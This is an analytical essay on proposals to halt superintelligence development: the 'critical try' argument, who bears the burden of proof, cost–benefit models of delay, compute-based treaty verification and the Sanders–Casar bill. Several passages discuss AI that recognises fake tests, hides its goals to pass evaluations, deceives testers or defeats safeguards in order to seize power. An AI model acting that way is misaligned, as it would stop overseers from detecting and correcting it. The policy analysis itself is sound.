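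Supporters of a halt would therefore do better to argue that the other enforceable rules protect too little. This is reasonable for Tarn's model, which passes its tests and comes from a company that obeys the law. It is less convincing for weaker models, because governments can combine rules. If security requirements, monitoring and incident investigations each independently stopped 80% of dangerous failures, only 0.8% would get past all three. Rough independence is plausible for many accidents and careless misuse, but much less so for a superintelligence that understands all three safeguards and acts only when it can defeat them together.

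## Irreversibility and the burden of proof

People usually make a technology safer by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Lawmakers required seat belts only after many people had died in car crashes. Premise 3 implies that this approach is unsafe for superintelligence, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix anything. Someone would have to decide whether a system was safe before it had a chance to fail, and the decision would depend heavily on whether developers had to prove it safe or opponents had to prove it dangerous.

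### One critical try

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. Before that point, developers can try another alignment method if one fails, but the method they are using when they reach it has to work.

They worry partly that a more capable AI will behave differently, but also that it will have an option earlier systems lacked. Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator, so you first make him the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. He has no army to intimidate parliament with, so you don't learn what he would do if he had one.

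Testers can give an AI a fake opportunity to seize power, but this only works on an AI that can be fooled, and one capable of seizing power might recognize the fake. They could also study an AI's internals to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this prediction would rest on a theory of how AI systems think, which nobody could safely test in the one case where it had to be right.

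Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability*, compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so its engineers could correct some mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve during the flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no ground test had reproduced the eleven-month flight.

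These examples show that a first attempt can fail despite careful preparation, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before it failed, and he accepts that space probes succeed more often than not. His more important claim is that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates two claims. The first is that an AI will at some point be able to take over the world, and that people could not learn from their mistake if it did. This may be true, but it isn't alarming in itself. When you drink a bottle of water, you could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but you are right not to worry. The second claim, that developers cannot learn enough beforehand, makes the critical try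 frightening. People do sometimes learn enough beforehand, as they did before the first moon landing.

Carlsmith also thinks people might avoid giving any single AI the chance to take over by spreading power widely and improving defences. But they would probably need other AI systems to keep each one in check, and those systems might then be able to take over together. He thinks this would be harder to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a plan to have superintelligences police one another would itself have to work the first time.

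### Learning from each generation

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sharp division between before and after. (Matthew Barnett works at the AI company Mechanize and is not the Barnett at MIRI.) They point out that many levels of power lie between a helpless system and one that can conquer the world. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through these levels too, which would let people see and correct problems. As evidence, they say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released models, observed problems and fixed them in later versions.

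Gradual progress doesn't remove the critical try. If AI becomes slightly more powerful each month, there can still be a month in which it first becomes able to take over. But gradual progress makes that system more like its predecessor, so lessons from the predecessor are more likely to apply. In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Sam Marks, who led Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, wrote that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can lower it by working with weaker systems first. He described the disagreement as being about how much they can lower it.

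The same gradual progress can carry very different levels of risk. Suppose there are five generations of AI systems and the first has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe. If developers learn fast enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total risk is about 1.9%. If the risk stays at 1%, the total is 4.9%. If the systems become dangerous faster than developers learn and the risk doubles with each generation, the total is 28%.

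In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that developers can make each AI system safe by studying the one before it. The company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people in every area, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

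MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that continuous change can still be fast. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's world more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and the transformation to begin within a few years. Small steps help developers less if they have no time to study each one before taking the next.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, as people who expect to learn from each generation would predict. But he also warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence, and that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

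Yudkowsky and Soares use a physics example to help show when gradual learning works. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which agree with an enormous number of observations. A regulator should still refuse, because Newton's laws are inaccurate at very high speeds, and the only warnings are small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

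However, the scientists could have tested faster and faster ships. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship's clock runs about 0.5% slow, which is easy to measure. They would have found the error in Newton's laws long before it could ruin the delivery, because it grows gradually with speed. A misaligned AI might give no such warning if it behaved well until it could win. So the value of gradual progress depends on whether early misaligned systems make visible mistakes. Today's models often do, as their system cards show, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, is a reason to doubt that this will last.

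### Who has to prove what

Under ordinary product regulation, a company can sell a product until the state or someone who was hurt shows that it is harmful. Licensing requires the company to show that the product is safe enough before selling it. Both systems lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but when it is inconclusive, ordinary regulation allows the product and licensing blocks it.

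If premise 1 is true, the evidence about a superintelligence will always be inconclusive, so whoever has the burden of proof will lose, which is why the two sides argue so much about who has it. MIRI's response says that if a company is building something far more intelligent than humanity, which it doesn't know how to control and thinks might cause extinction, the company must demonstrate that its creation won't kill everyone. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made the related complaint that OpenAI's page subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

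A rule also has to specify how strong the proof must be. A licensing authority could ask a developer to show that the risk of catastrophe is below 5%, or below one in a million. A system might meet the first standard but take centuries to meet the second.

### The Tegmark and Ball debate

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated these issues in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has a transcript. Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

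Tegmark wants governments to regulate AI like medicines. A company would have to give independent experts quantitative evidence about benefits and harms. The requirements would be light for a translation program and strict for the most powerful systems. The law could require the company to show, for example, that its system would not overthrow the US government, without having to define superintelligence. Tegmark thinks nobody could yet show this for a superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years until someone could. His licensing system would therefore begin by halting at least the development of superintelligence, while companies kept building AI tools that people can control.

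Ball replies that "you can't prove a negative". Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for instance that the turbines meet a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone can write such statements for a system that does almost everything. He says that if Tegmark's side could specify a test that would reassure them, AI companies would probably run it without a law requiring it.

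This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but Tegmark asks for evidence that the risk is small, which aviation regulators also expect. However, as Ball points out, engineers know which properties of a turbine make a crash unlikely, and nobody knows the equivalent for alignment. Ball concludes that the standards are premature, though Tegmark could fairly answer that this lack of knowledge is a reason to hold back the product.

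Ball prefers to release a technology first, handle proven harms through the courts, and then turn experience into standards over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence, Ball said, "After super intelligence, maybe, yes". He concedes that liability works badly for the largest disasters, which no company could pay for.

But Ball's approach allows for changes of mind, and he gives an example. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because he did not think the next models would be able to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Then OpenAI released o1, which could reason through problems step by step and did much better at biology and hacking. Ball decided that the risk had risen and later supported SB 53. Waiting for evidence worked here because the ability became visible before a disaster, but the danger in Premise 3 might not become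 visible in time.

Ball also fears how a licensing authority would use its power. He imagines a future GPT-7 that advances science but puts people out of work. He expects that all nine US Supreme Court justices would vote no if asked whether it would take over the world. But a panel that included unions and other affected groups, and had a broader instruction to prevent harm, might block it anyway. And if only one approved group could study superintelligence during a ban, that group would have a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark agrees that the process could become political, and says he would gladly start with a single requirement about overthrowing the government. Legislators could write that narrow rule, but Ball has reason to doubt that it would stay narrow.

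Ball put the chance of an extinction-scale AI catastrophe at about 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies remain free to launch superintelligence without proving anything first.

Since the debate, some leaders of AI companies have moved towards binding rules. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for mandatory testing for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Ball still disagrees, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes his objection that an executive order from the Trump administration was preparing "a model licensing regime".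 But mandatory testing does not necessarily shift the burden of proof. If officials can block a model only after a test shows that it is dangerous, the state still has to prove harm, and a model that hides its goals will pass the test.

### Precaution in both directions

Tegmark's position resembles the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should not introduce something new until they have good reason to think it won't do serious harm. Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, describes two versions in an interview with James Pethokoukis, published as *Regulating AI* (2024). The strict version allows a technology only if someone can guarantee it will do no harm, while the weaker version allows it with restrictions that keep the harm below a set level.

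Howell thinks the principle suits medicines better than AI, because researchers know roughly whom a medicine might hurt and how. Her example of misplaced caution is the old rule that someone carrying a flag had to walk in front of a car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, but cars were easier to control. The rule also led pedestrians to watch for the flag instead of learning how cars behaved.

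The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict principle, taken literally, forbids every choice, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die of the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and blocking it. It would also forbid a halt, which might delay a cure for cancer or create the monopoly that Ball fears.

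People often overlook the risks of precautions because they look only at the risks of the new technology. Sunstein still defended a narrower precautionary principle for the worst catastrophes, one that takes the downsides of precautions into account. Supporters of a halt can accept all this, but they then have to compare extinction with delay and argue that extinction is so much worse that a halt is justified despite its downsides.

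### When waiting is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a superintelligence built now causes a catastrophe, and q the probability if people wait before building it. Success brings a benefit B, catastrophe causes a loss L, and waiting costs c. The expected values are:

- Build now: (1 − p)B − pL
- Wait, then build: (1 − q)B − qL − c

Subtracting the first from the second gives (p − q)(B + L) − c, so waiting is better when **(p − q)(B + L) > c**. B appears because a catastrophe also destroys the benefits people would otherwise have had.

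Suppose p = 10%, q = 5%, B = 1 and L = 20, so that a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as success is good. Waiting is then worth up to 0.05 × 21 = 1.05, so people should wait even if doing so loses slightly more than the whole benefit of a successful superintelligence.

This result sounds absurd, but it happens because never building is better than both building now and waiting. Never building has an expected value of 0, compared with −1.1 for building now and −0.05 for waiting, even if the delay itself does no harm. Building beats never building only if the risk is below B/(B + L), which here is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. With these numbers, a halt that ended when the risk fell to 5% would end slightly too soon.

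| L, when B = 1 | Most that cutting the risk from 10% to 5% is worth | Value of building now, at 10% risk | Risk below which building beats never building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 1.05 | −1.10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5.05 | −9.10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05 | −99.10 | 0.1% |

The model also helps explain the debate. At L = 20, removing Tegmark's 90% risk entirely would be worth 18.9, while removing Ball's 0.01% would be worth only 0.0021. But Ball could accept a higher estimate of the risk and still oppose licensing, because he thinks licensing has major drawbacks and might not reduce the risk.

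If alignment can never be verified, q stays equal to p, so waiting gains nothing and still loses c. The choice is then between building now and never building. At a risk of 10%, in the table, never building is better if L is 20, but building now is better if L is 5. A permanent version of premise 1 can therefore support either side, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits.

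However, q could fall even if nobody could verify alignment. Researchers might find training methods that produce safer systems but be unable to measure how much safer they are. Waiting would still help, but nobody would know when to stop waiting.

Verification would also help by letting people reject the dangerous systems. Suppose the 10% is an average, with each system equally likely to have a risk of 1% or 19%. With L = 20, building a system is worth 0.79 at 1% risk and −2.99 at 19%. If a reliable test could tell the two kinds apart, people would build only the safer kind, and the expected value would rise from −1.1 to about 0.4, minus whatever is lost by waiting for the test.

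### Whose losses count

The size of L depends on whose lives count. It is enormous if it includes all the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

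Suppose people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000. Success would add 960 years and catastrophe would take away 40, so building gives people a longer life expectancy than never building if the risk of catastrophe is below 96%.

Even so, waiting can be worthwhile. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% adds about 50 years to the average person's life expectancy. Each year of delay lowers that average by about seven years, because roughly 0.75% of people die each year and miss the chance at the longer life. People should therefore accept a delay of about seven years to halve the risk. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

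A longer delay must reduce risk by more to be worthwhile. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. A cut that large is plausible if the risk starts at 30%, but hard to achieve if it starts at 10%.

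Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, thinks Bostrom's paper mostly argues for rushing ahead, and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom says the paper leaves out other important factors and does not settle which timing would be best overall. The result depends mostly on the choice to ignore future generations, which many people who worry about extinction would reject.

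### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows p or q, and a halt lowers q only if people use the time well. Some of the most useful research may need the systems a halt would forbid, which is Ball's objection to waiting for proof. Pachocki says much of the progress on alignment has come alongside general progress in AI. For example, human feedback helped developers train early AI assistants to behave, and researchers could not monitor a model's chain of thought until models had one. A halt that allowed research on existing models would avoid part of this problem, but researchers could not test their methods on stronger ones.

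The cost c may also include new dangers. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, for instance by securing computer networks. This argument is strongest if hostile groups or governments keep building AI during the halt.

Waiting could make a catastrophe more likely if it lets a less careful rival finish first. Suppose a careful developer can cut the risk from 10% to 5% by waiting, but there is then a 50% chance that a careless rival finishes first with a system whose risk is 15%. The overall risk is half of 5% plus half of 15%, which is 10%, the same as if the developer had not waited. If the rival's chance of finishing first is above 50%, waiting increases the risk.

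Ball made this objection about China, saying that the United States would be badly hurt if it slowed down while others did not. Tegmark answered that there are two races. One is for economic and military advantage, which a country can win with AI tools it controls. The other is to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and he does not believe China's leaders would let a Chinese company build one, because it could remove them from power. That gives China a motive to stop, but its leaders may think the risk is lower than Tegmark does, or suspect that the United States will carry on in secret.

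## Whether a halt can be checked

Premise 4 is that inspectors can check compliance with a ban on building superintelligence, because building it takes chips and facilities they can find. The most detailed plan for such a ban is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would set detailed limits and coordinate inspections. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

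### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose limits on training runs based on FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show officials all its code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

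The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by then developers had trained at least 50 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The draft would instead ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Owners would also have to keep any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) at a registered site open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such group. After that, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

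Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because such a small group would train models slowly. On optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered group could therefore train small models, but would need two years to break the ban.

### Finding the chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. A small one is much easier to hide but takes longer to train a model. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need for training, using the same assumptions about efficiency. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the last column assumes, for illustration, 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2025.

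| H100-equivalent chips | Could inspectors find the site? | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | No need, as the group is legal | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the ban in 12 days, and inspectors might never notice. But under this assumption, its owner would still be decades away from a superintelligence. A cheat who wanted one within a few years would need at least 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a secret project to build a superintelligence than for small breaches of the draft's limits.

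In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend that inspectors find smaller groups by tracking chips, because they think searching for rogue data centres would be difficult. New chips are fairly easy to track because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too.

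Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Police and inspectors could look through sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and reward whistleblowers. But even a very thorough search might miss too many chips. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. Those chips would be dangerous mainly if one cheat could bring them together, and a site big enough to hold them would be conspicuous.

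The draft also relies on each government to search its own territory, with international inspectors watching. A government that wanted to hide chips could search badly on purpose. Other states could use their spies, or demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve these inspections, and it makes its proactive decisions by consensus. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Military and intelligence data centres might also get less intrusive inspections, which would make them an obvious place to hide a project.

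### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell this apart from forbidden training. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would allow a chatbot to answer questions but make large-scale training impractical. Operators could also declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors could rerun some of the calculations to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

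Nuclear inspectors already do similar work. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. AI inspectors would also have to be on site, at least at first, because chips don't yet have secure built-in controls for remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that ideal controls able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

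They also cite a study from outside MIRI in which Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification. Having several layers helps because a cheat who can fake the power readings, for example, still has to deceive the inspectors who rerun the calculations.

A more serious gap has grown since MIRI published the draft. Slow cables stop chips from training a large model but not from running one, and people could use a sufficiently capable model to do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but that once models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

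That point now looks much closer. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that checks able to withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult to build.

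Inspectors could also use a chip register for purposes other than a halt. Scher and Thiergart sketch a way to check that every frontier AI project follows a safety case, the kind of rule supporters of licensing want. If inspectors can find the chips, both a halt and licensing become easier to enforce. Premise 4 answers an objection to a halt but gives no reason to prefer a halt to licensing.

### Why a limit on computation wears out

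Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. This decline would gradually undermine these limits. After t years, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ FLOP, which equals 10²² when t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed for what took 10²⁴ at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
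|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 1 week |

After 4.2 years, someone could use 16 unregistered chips for a week to secretly train a model that the ban was originally meant to prevent.

To keep giving the same protection, officials would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

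Some of this progress has probably happened already. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 4.3 in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026. In that case, a developer who stayed within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit today could train a model roughly as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rate of progress is uncertain, so the hundredfold fall in the computation needed could take 6.6 years, at a factor of two a year, or 2.9 years, at a factor of five. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such jump.

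However, the 4.2 years are not an estimate of the time until superintelligence, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 was not especially dangerous. If training a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, progress at this rate would take 6.3 years to reduce that to 10²⁴ and 10.5 years to reduce it to 10²². The trend also comes from an industry that spends heavily on large experiments. A ban on large training runs would rule out many of them, so progress would probably slow even if research stayed legal.

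But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If the computation needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion in twenty years. The trend is unlikely to continue that far, but a limit on computation could fail long before then, so they would also restrict research. If restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.2, the computation needed would take 38 years to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴, instead of 6.3.

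### Policing research

The draft would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many unregistered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a long halt work.

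Research is much harder to inspect than chips. A new training method may need only a few pages of code, and its inventor can keep it secret. Scher and colleagues are encouraged that few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar techniques in any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because such techniques would be evidence of forbidden research.

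A research group that wanted to evade the halt could keep each training run just under the reporting limit. With 16 chips, it could do about 50 week-long experiments a year this way. The research would be illegal, but the training runs would not reveal it. Counting researchers also becomes a less useful check if AI models can do more of the research.

American nuclear law shows that governments can restrict knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. Whether the US Constitution allows this remains unresolved. A government building a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can detect the effort even if the knowledge has spread. The draft agreement treats chips as the equivalent of these materials, but as training methods improve, a violator needs fewer of them.

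Treaty negotiators sometimes exclude activities they cannot check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Negotiators of an AI halt might exclude research for the same reason, but limits on computation would then become ineffective sooner, because researchers would keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computation.

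### Defining what is forbidden

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could not apply this definition to a system that did not exist yet, and testing a finished system against it would be as hard as testing that system for alignment.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model could do, but nobody can confidently predict this. For the legal part of the problem, they propose that officials presume anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

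Inspectors can check whether developers comply with a limit on training computation, but such a limit also bans harmless systems. None of the models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 was a superintelligence, so a limit set there would have banned them all unnecessarily. Raising the limit would allow more harmless models, but it would also make it easier for a dangerous model trained with little computation to stay under it.

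People who want to slow AI down without halting it face the same choice. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, in a November 2026 essay, called for governments to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers capping the computation companies use for AI research, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A cap could make research easier to police, because inspectors would only have to measure how much computation researchers used, without understanding their ideas.

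### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid AI systems mostly on the basis of what they can do. The sponsors' summary, issued on 3 September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The definition also includes AI that someone could easily modify to match human performance.

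On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. An AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks would have been a superintelligence under the September summary, so the ban that the sponsors announced that day might have made Astra illegal.

When Casar and Sanders unveiled the bill three weeks later, its definition covered AI that "exceeds" human cognition, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That excludes a system that only equals people, but a court would still have to decide which people a system must exceed, and at how many tasks. The answer could matter a great deal to a defendant, because *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could carry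 up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors also tried to stop development before it reached superintelligence. Their bill would ban any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Testers can demonstrate such traits before a superintelligence exists, which is an advantage over a ban on superintelligence alone. But testers can miss a trait that a model hides, so the rule works best against systems that are bad at hiding their traits.

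Del Schlangen complains in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that companies have already built, citing the sponsors' own press release, which says today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The complaint seems right on a literal reading of the bill. Researchers have also caught many current models deceiving people in tests. Yet Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs.

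If the sponsors want to outlaw today's most advanced models, a limit on training computation would do so more clearly. If they don't, prosecutors would have to choose which of the many offending models to pursue, and companies could not know in advance whether they would be prosecuted.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This part of the bill is easier to defend. Before training a model, nobody can be sure what it will be able to do, so a company could nearly always deny that it meant to build a forbidden one. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a company whose last model could hack into computers has good reason to expect that the next one can too.

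### Reasons to cheat

Inspectors deter cheating only if they are likely enough to catch it in time. Suppose a government expects to gain G if it secretly builds a superintelligence, and to lose P if others catch and stop it. If the chance of getting caught is d, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − d)G is greater than dP. To deter it, d must therefore be above G/(G + P). If the gain is ten times the loss, inspectors need at least a 91% chance of catching the project before it succeeds.

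The required chance depends heavily on what leaders believe. A leader who agrees with Tegmark that nobody could control a superintelligence would see G as zero or negative, and so would have no reason to cheat even if inspections were poor. Donald Trump appeared to see G as very large when he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. A halt is thus easiest to enforce among governments that already accept premises 1 and 3.

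The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and historians generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, built nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea, which joined and later left. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence must not allow even one such failure.

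A government could violate the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and taking over its own registered sites, where the treaty had gathered all the chips. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, so other states would have to act before then. Scher and colleagues note that large registered sites would be easier for other states to disable. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give the world a decade or more of warning, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

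Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, states could disrupt the project using "other means at their disposal", which could include force. In his 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote explicitly that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat might deter a small country, but against the United States or China it could start a nuclear war. A halt between those two countries would depend mainly on both governments continuing to want it.

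### Halting alone

A country or company that stops by itself doesn't need inspectors to check that its rivals have stopped, because it has decided to stop regardless of what they do. But it gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

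The Sanders–Casar bill would begin with a pause in the United States alone and require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department towards international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. According to Cappelletti, the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

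Anthropic tried something much smaller. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

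Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so Anthropic would gain about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small mainly because research continues during the delay, and researchers can use what they learn when pretraining begins. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as computation for the same reason.

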